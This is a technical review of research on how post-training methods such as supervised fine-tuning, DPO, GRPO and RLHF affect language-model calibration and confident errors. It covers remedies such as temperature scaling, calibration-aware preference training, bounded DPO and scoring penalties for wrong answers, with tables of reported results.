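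In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the main training objectives by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. Some examples showed the model an answer and asked whether it was correct. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For math and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

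| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but ECE improved under all three methods, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the better ECE after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence about which objective can repair the model's confidence than about which one first distorted it.

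On trivia questions, GRPO made the model underconfident about some answers and overconfident about others. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, average confidence rounded to zero in the four lowest groups, although 14–30% of those answers were right. It was 0.01 in a group with 44% accuracy and 0.96 in the next group, with 67% accuracy. This pattern is close to what a reward for correctness encourages. When a correct "Yes" or "No" earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns nothing, the best policy is to say "Yes" with certainty whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" with certainty otherwise.

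After supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the group with 44% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.46. The data labeled answers as correct or incorrect, so this training directly taught the skill that the test measured. But the GRPO model learned from the same labels, which suggests that the difference came from the training objective rather than the information available.

Training for correct answers may also make models less willing to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in math and science. Reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers or by imitating models trained that way, and neither kind of training usually includes many questions the model should decline.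 However, many of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, so the result is better evidence about recognizing faulty questions than about recognizing gaps in the model's own knowledge.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions. They tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Many of the PopQA questions are about obscure subjects. Each model gave its most likely answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95.

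The last column below, which follows from their counts, shows how many of the answers at or above 0.95 were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Increase | ECE, base → post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1 times | 0.097 → 0.378 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4 times | 0.042 → 0.400 | 3% → 26% |
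| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7 times | 0.018 → 0.262 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0 times | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8 times | 0.066 → 0.371 | 4% → 23% |

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real factual mistakes, so faulty grading explains very little of the increase.

Right answers became more confident too. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the share of right answers with a token probability of at least 0.95 rose from 11% to 49%, while the share of wrong answers above that threshold rose from 0.4% to 5%. Token probability still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones after post-training, but a cut-off of 0.95 was much less safe. Lower accuracy also contributed to the rise in ECE. The model's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, which could account for roughly 0.10 of the 0.244 increase.

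It is uncertain exactly how many times more confident errors the models make after post-training, because the paper's tables use different prompts and give different counts. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model has 38 confident errors in one table, 23 in another and 63 in a third. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors increase by a factor of 35.4 in the main comparison but 10.0 in the experiment on chat templates. Post-training lowers accuracy by about 8 to 11 points in the main table but raises it in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increase in all of these comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

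Some of the increase comes from the prompt format. Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Huang and colleagues tested three models without it:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, with chat template | Post-trained, without chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
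| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. Removing it left 51% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and only about 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. These results support a weaker claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. The bare prompt also lacked the two example questions that the base models received, so it did not completely isolate the effect of the weights. Users normally encounter these models with the template, so the counts with the template better describe ordinary use.

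Post-training also weakened the usual way of catching errors by resampling. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among several sampled answers. Researchers group the answers that mean the same thing and calculate how widely the samples are spread across the groups. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the post-trained ones, barely better than chance. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors ten times, 68.4% were stable, meaning the same wrong answer came back repeatedly.

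Other signals remained more informative. Among answers at or above 0.95, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible tokens still distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 in Mistral-7B and 0.73 in Qwen3-8B. Simple classifiers trained on Mistral-7B's internal activations did somewhat better, at about 0.74 to 0.81 in the base model and 0.74 to 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. The activations therefore contained about as much information about which answers were doubtful after DPO as before it, although agreement between the model's samples had become almost useless for identifying those answers.

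Some of this information can also affect what a model writes. When Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to write "I do not know" if it was uncertain, the instruction removed 74.8% of its confident errors and 34.8% of its confident right answers. Abstention was therefore related to correctness, but it greatly reduced coverage. The same instruction removed only 7.8% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B and 5.0% in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

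### Which stage causes the damage

Huang and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Tulu 3, which started from LLaMA-3.1-8B, to separate the stages of post-training. The entropy in the last column measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
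| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest proportional increase and DPO the largest absolute one. Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout. This matters because a fixed cut-off can mislead when answer length changes. In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors seemed to fall from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, whose less predictable wording lowers the average token probability. With a cut-off of 0.80 instead, confident errors rose slightly, from 1,341 to 1,473.

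In an earlier experiment, most of the harm to calibration came from supervised fine-tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and responses, then continued with RLHF. They measured the ECE of the model's token probabilities on ordinary text, Wikipedia facts and MMLU questions. Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, and more passes through the data worsened it further. RLHF then did no significant additional harm, even after three passes.

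The RLHF stage in this experiment was fairly light. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, and found that it also limited the damage from supervised fine-tuning. The model was also already miscalibrated when RLHF began. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF need not make calibration much worse, but it is weak evidence about heavier preference training in other models. A rise in errors made with confidence above 0.95 might also not show up in ECE if they were only a small share of the answers.

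Supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration for Zhu and colleagues but greatly improved it for Xie and colleagues, though both used essentially the same loss. The difference probably comes from the data. This loss encourages probabilities that match the training data, which helps only if those data resemble the questions the model will be asked. Xie and colleagues trained on the tasks they tested, and for math and trivia they used answers sampled from the model itself. The most harmful dataset in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model. They suspect that its responses were too similar to one another. The responses may also have included facts that LLaMA-7B had not learned in pretraining, which would have trained it to make confident statements without a basis for them. A less repetitive dataset written by volunteers harmed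 calibration less.

### What a temperature can repair

If post-training mostly makes probabilities too extreme, developers may be able to correct much of the resulting overconfidence afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested this on an RLHF-trained model that looked badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions. Adjusting its probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on all three.

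A model calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Applying a temperature means dividing every logit by the same number before the conversion. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.95 becomes 0.76, and 0.60 becomes 0.54.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's most likely answer to each question, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives that answer. With two options, the ranking of answers by confidence and the AUROC also stay the same. With more options, the ranking can shift a little. Adjusting the temperature therefore works well when the model's confidence is in the right order but too extreme.

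The Qwen3-4B model that Xie and colleagues started from appears to be such a case. On a set of yes-or-no questions, nine of the ten confidence groups had an average confidence that rounded to 1.000, but accuracy across those groups rose steadily from 65% to nearly 100%. The probabilities still ranked the answers usefully, though they differed only beyond the third decimal place. Temperature scaling could spread them out again. It may also reverse some of the rise in confident errors that Huang and colleagues measured, because more errors exceed a fixed confidence cut-off whenever a model becomes more confident about everything.

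Rescaling cannot separate answers that have the same probability, and one temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident about trivia and underconfident about arithmetic. It also leaves the model's most likely wording unchanged, so a user still reads "The capital is Sydney" without a hedge. Sampling at a higher temperature varies the answers, but Huang and colleagues found that this barely helped to detect confident errors. In Mistral-7B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the AUROC of agreement between samples only from 0.51 to 0.55.

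Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Later results are mixed. GRPO left the AUROC of Qwen3-4B almost unchanged, so the model's confidence still separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as before. DPO lowered the AUROC of the same model, and RLHF lowered the AUROC of stated confidence in the models that Leng and colleagues trained. Rescaling the confidence values would not reverse those losses.

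## Preference training aimed at confident errors

Ordinary preference data contain little information about when a model should be less confident in its answer. Some developers therefore build training pairs from a model's own confident errors, while others change the loss so that training inflates confidence less.

### Building the pairs

To collect confident errors, a developer has the model answer each question many times, grades the answers against known solutions, and records the model's confidence in each one. Wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off, such as a token probability of 0.95, become the rejected responses. Grading is essential because high confidence alone doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Using the model's own errors also helps, since training against a mistake achieves little if the model would never have made it.

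In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method, CRew-DPO, to math problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 30 solutions to each problem. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. They paired every right solution with every wrong one for the same problem, then trained with DPO on the pairs with the largest difference in confidence.

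The mistakes this rule selects depend on the sign of the difference, which Du and colleagues do not specify. The most natural reading is the right solution's confidence minus the wrong one's. The largest differences would then come from pairs such as 0.98 for the right solution and 0.30 for the wrong one, where the model already doubted its mistake. A confident error would have a small or negative difference, so the rule would mostly leave it out.

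The training still made the model's confidence a better guide to which solution was correct on RewardMATH, a test that gives ten solutions to each problem, only one of them correct. Choosing the solution whose final answer had the highest token probability picked the correct one 27.1% of the time before training and 38.7% after two rounds of CRew-DPO on competition problems. DPO on randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong solutions reached only 29.2%, so selecting pairs by confidence seems to have helped. Two rounds of CRew-DPO on grade-school problems reached only 29.8%.

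RewardMATH compares solutions to the same problem, so a model could rank them well and still be equally confident on problems it solves and problems it fails. ECE or AUROC across problems would have helped to test for this, but Du and colleagues did not report either.

### Three choices for the preferred response

Suppose the rejected response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The developer could pair it with any of three preferred responses:

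| Preferred response | Example | What the pair teaches | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | "The capital is Canberra." | Which city is right | The model stays just as assured when it doesn't know |
| The same answer, hedged | "It may be Sydney, but I'm not sure." | To express doubt about this answer | The model hedges everything |
| An abstention | "I don't know." | To decline this question | The model declines questions it could answer |

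When the preferred response is a correct answer, it sounds as sure as the rejected one, so the pair contains no information about when to express doubt. Training on the pair can still remove a confident error by teaching the model the right answer. But if the model has no other basis for choosing that answer, the training may also encourage it to assert things it does not know.

In a wrong-over-wrong pair, both responses are wrong but one is preferred. If both answer "Sydney" and only the preferred one hedges, the loss acts mostly on the hedge. The developer needs to know only that Sydney is wrong, not the right answer. The preferred response can also be the one with the smaller error, such as a date that is off by 2 years instead of 90. Pairs of that kind teach the model to make smaller mistakes without teaching it to be less confident in them.

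Abstaining avoids the error but lowers coverage. It also gives the user less information than a hedged answer, which the user can at least check.

### Why pairs fix an order but not a level

Pairs that prefer a plain, unhedged answer when it is right can prevent blanket hedging, but they don't set a level of confidence. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the questions in some group and gets a share *a* of them right. For every right answer, the data contain a pair that prefers plain wording to hedged wording. For every wrong answer, they contain a pair that prefers the hedge. Write Δ for how much training has raised the log probability of the plain wording relative to the hedged one. The average DPO loss is then:

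Average loss = −a × log σ(βΔ) − (1 − a) × log σ(−βΔ)

This loss is lowest when βΔ = log(a ÷ (1 − a)). If the model is right 60% of the time, βΔ is about 0.41, so if β is 0.1, the gap Δ is about 4.1. A model that began by using both wordings equally often would then use the plain one 98% of the time. If it were right 40% of the time, it would hedge 98% of the time. The model learns from the pairs whether its accuracy on these questions is above or below 50%, but the pairs don't link any wording to an accuracy of 60%.

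The mix of pairs determines where the model switches. With three hedge-preferring pairs for each wrong answer and one plain-preferring pair for each right answer, the switch would move from 50% to 75% accuracy. If the developer leaves out the plain-preferring pairs, the first term of the loss disappears. More hedging then always lowers the loss, so the model learns to hedge every answer. The same argument applies to abstentions.

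A balanced mix makes informative hedges possible but does not guarantee them, because the model also needs some internal signal that separates questions it tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. A measure of discrimination is needed to show that the model has learned to use such a signal, and only some studies report one. None of the studies in this section measured how often the trained models hedged in ordinary wording or abstained, so their results can't show whether training changed coverage or led to blanket hedging.

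### Pairs that differ only in stated confidence

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models score high stated confidence higher whatever the quality of the response, used pairs of this kind to correct the bias. They took responses from existing preference datasets and made two copies of each, one with a high confidence rating (7 to 10) and one with a low rating (0 to 3). They then fine-tuned the reward model R on two comparisons:

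Loss = −log σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) )

The first term raises the score for confidence in good responses, and the second raises the score for doubt about bad ones. Balancing the two prevents blanket hedging. The researchers used the corrected reward model in RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and called the method PPO-M.

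PPO-M is easy to apply because it requires no answer key. But a "chosen" response is only one that was preferred to another, so the data can pair high confidence with a well-written mistake. The ratings also never include a 5 and are random within each range, so nothing in the data links an 8 to 80% accuracy.

A second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how the reward is calculated. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

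Reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 2 earns a reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with zero confidence. A response that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with zero confidence. Stating zero confidence always earns the running average, whatever the quality of the response. Because the reward is linear in confidence, the model does best by stating full confidence when the expected score is above average and zero otherwise. Like PPO-M, PPO-C encourages the model to sort its answers into better and worse ones, but does not reward it for stating 60% confidence when 60% is accurate.

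Both methods usually improved calibration. Their effect on discrimination was mixed, as the results for Llama3-8B show when it answered without reasoning first:

| Dataset | ECE: PPO | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | AUROC: PPO-M | AUROC: PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
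| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.534 |

On SciQ, the model became better calibrated but worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE by almost three-quarters and barely changed AUROC, much as in Change A of the worked example, where the model lowered its confidence in every answer. On math, the model solved only 12% of the problems after PPO-M, and an ECE of 0.839 is possible only if its average stated confidence was still very high, so the training had done little to reduce its confidence where it was wrong most often.

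Leng and colleagues had more success when they applied the same comparisons directly to the language model. Their calibrated DPO (CDPO) adds the two terms above to the ordinary DPO loss, replacing R with the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. They started from a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO and, as a control, gave another copy more ordinary DPO on the same data. They tested both models on six datasets, with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 comparisons.

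CDPO had a higher AUROC than the control in 9 of the 12 comparisons and a lower ECE in 10. On GSM8K with reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.718 and ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.189. On SciQ without reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.724 but ECE worsened from 0.015 to 0.097, so the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better while matching its accuracy less closely. The method failed on an object-counting task, where AUROC with reasoning fell from 0.559 to 0.514.

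The control matters because extra training on this data improved ECE in most comparisons even without the confidence terms. The AUROC gains are good evidence that CDPO taught Mistral-7B something about which of its answers were doubtful, at least when it stated its confidence as a number.

### Adjusting token probabilities

Another approach is to repair token probabilities after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) took four models that had been through RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. This calibration-aware fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which is a proper scoring rule. It uses no preference pairs.

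On new questions from the same datasets, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly in all four models. ECE also fell on science questions from a dataset left out of training. But for two of the four models, adjusting the temperature lowered ECE on those science questions more than the training did, and it takes much less compute.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a version that trains the model to predict the words of the question and adds an explicit penalty for miscalibration. The penalty works in three steps:

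1. Sort the training questions into bins by the probability of the model's preferred letter.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
3. Train the model to move the probability of its preferred letter towards that accuracy.

All the answers in a bin get the same target for the preferred letter, so the penalty cannot directly separate right answers from wrong ones within the bin. A model trained with this penalty alone became calibrated by guessing. Its ECE fell almost to zero, but its accuracy dropped to 25%, which is chance on four-option questions.

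Combining the penalty with the training on questions and answers avoided this collapse. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on the datasets used in training, but only from 78% to 80% on the one left out. ECE on the training datasets fell from 0.195 to 0.090.

Xiao and colleagues did not measure AUROC. The earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning raised AUROC, is a better reason to think that this kind of fine-tuning improves discrimination.

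Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, instead add a calibration term during DPO itself. For each token, write c for the probability of the model's most likely token and z for an estimate of whether that token is right. The estimate z is above 0.5 when the reference token has a higher probability than every alternative. The term for a chosen response is the average over its tokens of:

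Calibration loss = z × (1 − c) + (1 − z) × c

For the rejected response, the method replaces z with 1 − z, which lowers the model's confidence when it predicts that response's tokens.

The formula is a smooth version of the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a model is right 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average difference of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40. For a fixed z, the calibration loss is also lowest at an extreme value of c. The loss therefore encourages certainty on chosen responses whenever the model's preferred token is likely to be right. Any improvement in calibration probably depends on the rejected responses, which push in the opposite direction.

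Calibration improved in practice. Parikh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five classification and multiple-choice datasets and found that ECE was 0.022 to 0.076 lower than with standard DPO, though still between 0.151 and 0.260. On the same model, they found that Xiao and colleagues' regularized method reduced ECE by only 0.009 to 0.041.

Parikh and colleagues did not report AUROC, but one of their tests gives indirect evidence about discrimination. They generated eight candidate answers to each question and kept the one whose label had the highest probability. With the CATTO-trained model, this was more accurate than generating a single answer on all five datasets. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.5%. With the standard DPO model, the procedure never helped, and it reduced accuracy on ANLI from 72.0% to 68.5%. CATTO therefore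 seems to have made confidence more useful for choosing among answers to the same question but, as with CRew-DPO, it is unclear whether confidence also identifies the questions the model gets wrong.

### Capping the gap in DPO

Huang and colleagues changed the loss instead of the data. Standard DPO rewards a wider gap without limit, but their bounded version stops doing so at a ceiling M:

Loss = −log σ( min(βΔ, M) )

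M = 3.8 × exp( −H ÷ log V )

H is the entropy of the starting model's probabilities for the first token of its response, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model is certain of the first token (H = 0) and would be about 1.4 if every token were equally likely (H = log V). Once βΔ passes the ceiling, widening the gap no longer changes the loss, so the pair stops affecting training. Pairs on which the starting model was less certain reach this point sooner.

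The method works like early stopping on each pair that the model has already fitted well. Its ceiling does not directly limit how confident the model can become. With β at 0.1, a ceiling of 3.8 allows a gap Δ of 38, and a gap of 10 was already enough for near-certainty in the earlier example with two answers. In a long response the gap is spread over many tokens, so it affects each one less.

The dependence on entropy also seems to matter little. The starting model's average first-token entropy on the test questions was 0.907, which would lower the ceiling only from 3.8 to about 3.5. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, Huang and colleagues compared standard DPO to one version with a fixed ceiling and nine with entropy-dependent ceilings. Standard DPO produced 153 errors with a token probability of at least 0.95, compared with 142 for the fixed ceiling and 138 to 143 for the entropy-dependent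 ones, so almost all of the benefit came from having a ceiling. The model before training made 140 such errors.

The main experiment compared the two losses over the long Mistral-7B-Instruct runs described earlier. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of AI-rated chat responses. Huang and colleagues did not select them for confident errors, so any effect on such errors had to come from the loss. The table gives the results on their 22,267 factual questions:

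| Passes through the data | Confident errors: standard → bounded | Accuracy: standard → bounded | ECE: standard → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 47.6% → 47.6% | 0.282 → 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 → 1,612 | 46.8% → 47.5% | 0.324 → 0.291 |
| 5 | 2,045 → 1,610 | 45.8% → 47.5% | 0.354 → 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 43.8% → 47.6% | 0.391 → 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 42.9% → 47.6% | 0.410 → 0.363 |

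After eight passes, the bounded model made 35.3% fewer confident errors than the standard one, and its accuracy was 3.8 points higher. Most of that difference comes from damage that standard training caused and the ceiling prevented. Before either kind of training, the model made 1,615 confident errors. Bounded training had removed only about 3.5% of them after eight passes and 8% after ten. A developer could also avoid most of the damage by stopping standard DPO after one pass.

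Calibration worsened even in the bounded model. Its ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, although accuracy stayed the same and confident errors fell. This can happen because ECE covers every answer, while the count of confident errors includes only wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95. For example, if the model's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.60 to 0.90, ECE tends to rise but the count doesn't change. A developer who tracked only the count would have concluded that the model was becoming more reliable.

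The size of this rise is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an ECE of 0.362 for what appears to be the same bounded model after one pass, and 0.357 for the starting model. If those are the comparable figures, ECE was roughly flat over the ten passes. Either way, there is no sign that the bounded loss improved calibration over the starting model.

Huang and colleagues did measure discrimination, but only among answers with a token probability of at least 0.95. Within that group, they tested how well three signals separated right answers from wrong ones:

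| Signal | AUROC before DPO | After standard DPO | After bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.658 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.714 |
| Entropy of the final token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.615 | 0.781 |

This is the most encouraging result for the method, because all three signals became more informative after DPO. A system that withholds doubtful answers could use these signals to catch more of the remaining confident errors. But that system would be separate from the model, so the result does not show that the model itself would hedge or abstain on those answers. The result also does not show whether confidence became more informative across all the questions.

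The benefit was also much smaller in other settings. Across four starting models, one pass of training with the ceiling produced 2.4% to 10.8% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. On a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, two passes produced 94 confident errors with the ceiling and 132 without it. In Qwen3-8B, standard DPO did not widen the gap much, and the ceiling made almost no difference.

### Whether models notice their own mistakes

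Another test is to ask a model to check its own answers. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school math problems and then judge each of its answers "PASS" or "FAIL". They compared the original model with two versions trained by DPO, one to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones and the other to prefer accurate verdicts on answers over inaccurate ones.

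The counts and the last column below follow from their percentages and sample sizes.

| Model | Accuracy | Own errors flagged | Right answers wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 13.4% | 51% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 10.2% | 40% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% (19 of 41) | 4.3% | 68% |

Both trained models failed to flag more than half of their own errors, while the original model failed to flag about a third. Training on solutions, which corresponds to choosing a correct answer as the preferred response, made the model more accurate, but it then flagged fewer of its mistakes, and a smaller share of its flags were correct. One would expect the same result from preference pairs that teach a model which answer is right but not when to doubt its answer.

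Training on verdicts had a more ambiguous effect. The model raised fewer false alarms and its flags became more reliable, but it missed more errors. It may have become more inclined to approve answers without getting better or worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. The mix of training pairs could explain this. If most of the answers in the training data were right, as they were in the test, most of the preferred verdicts were "PASS". A model can lower its loss on such data by approving more answers, right or wrong, just as it can learn to hedge on everything from data in which the hedge is usually preferred.

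With only 41 to 59 errors per model, the percentages are imprecise, although a drop of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The models also made different errors, and training on solutions may have removed the more obvious mistakes and left subtler ones that any model would find harder to spot. A fairer comparison would have all three models judge the same set of answers.

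## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

A numerical reward specifies how much better one response is than another, whereas a preference pair only ranks them. A developer can therefore use numerical rewards to set the probability of being correct above which an answer is worth giving.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a student who leaves a question blank gives up a chance of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews use this kind of grading, and the tenth gives only partial credit for abstaining.

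After pretraining, there are many facts a model can only guess. For example, it can't work out an obscure person's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have learned the date. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one that guesses.

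Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this incentive in an updated version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The error rates below follow from the scores they report.

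| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard avoided roughly two to four errors for each right answer it withheld. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so each would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. This demonstrates the incentive but does not show how much it has influenced developers' choices.

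### The break-even threshold

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some national exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ. If an answer has probability p of being right, then:

Expected score of answering = p − λ × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p > λ ÷ (1 + λ). That value is the break-even threshold. It is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which is a misprint.)

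A developer can get the same effect by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, an abstention worth 0.75 points also makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The two schemes differ only in the zero point and scale of their scores. GRPO removes both differences when it normalizes scores within a group of answers, so it would calculate the same advantages under either scheme.

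The size of the penalty also determines how much a model gains from distinguishing its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. In the worked example of 100 questions, the original model assigns every answer a 60% chance of being right. The model in Change C can separate 60 answers that are 90% likely to be right from 40 that are 15% likely. The table gives the best expected score each model can achieve by choosing when to answer.

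| Penalty λ | Break-even threshold | Original model | Model in Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the two models tie, because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for discrimination. With a penalty of 1 or 3, the model in Change C does better by answering only the 60 questions it is likely to get right. The original model has no basis for choosing among its questions, so it does best by answering all of them when the threshold is below 60% and none when it is above. A penalty can therefore make a model stop answering without teaching it which answers are wrong.

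No single penalty suits every use. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for is less harmful than a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a high one, and a test could check whether it adjusts its behavior to the stated penalty. They acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold in practice, and that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out hedges such as "I would guess".

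### When a hedge is the best response

Hedged answers need payoffs of their own. Suppose a developer uses these:

| Response | If right | If wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged answer | +1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
| Hedged answer | +0.5 | −1 | 1.5p − 1 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hedged answer beats abstaining when 1.5p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.67. An unhedged answer beats a hedged one when 5p − 4 > 1.5p − 1, or p > 0.86. The best policy is therefore to abstain below 0.67, hedge between 0.67 and 0.86, and answer without hedging above 0.86. At p = 0.75, for example, a hedged answer has an expected payoff of 0.125 and an unhedged one has −0.25.

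This middle band exists only when hedging reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Here it reduces the loss by three-quarters and the gain by half. If it halved both, a hedged wrong answer would lose 2 points, and the expected reward for hedging would be 2.5p − 2, exactly half that for answering plainly. Both would be zero at p = 0.8. Below that point abstaining is best, and above it the plain answer earns twice as much on average as the hedged one, so a model that maximizes this reward would never hedge.

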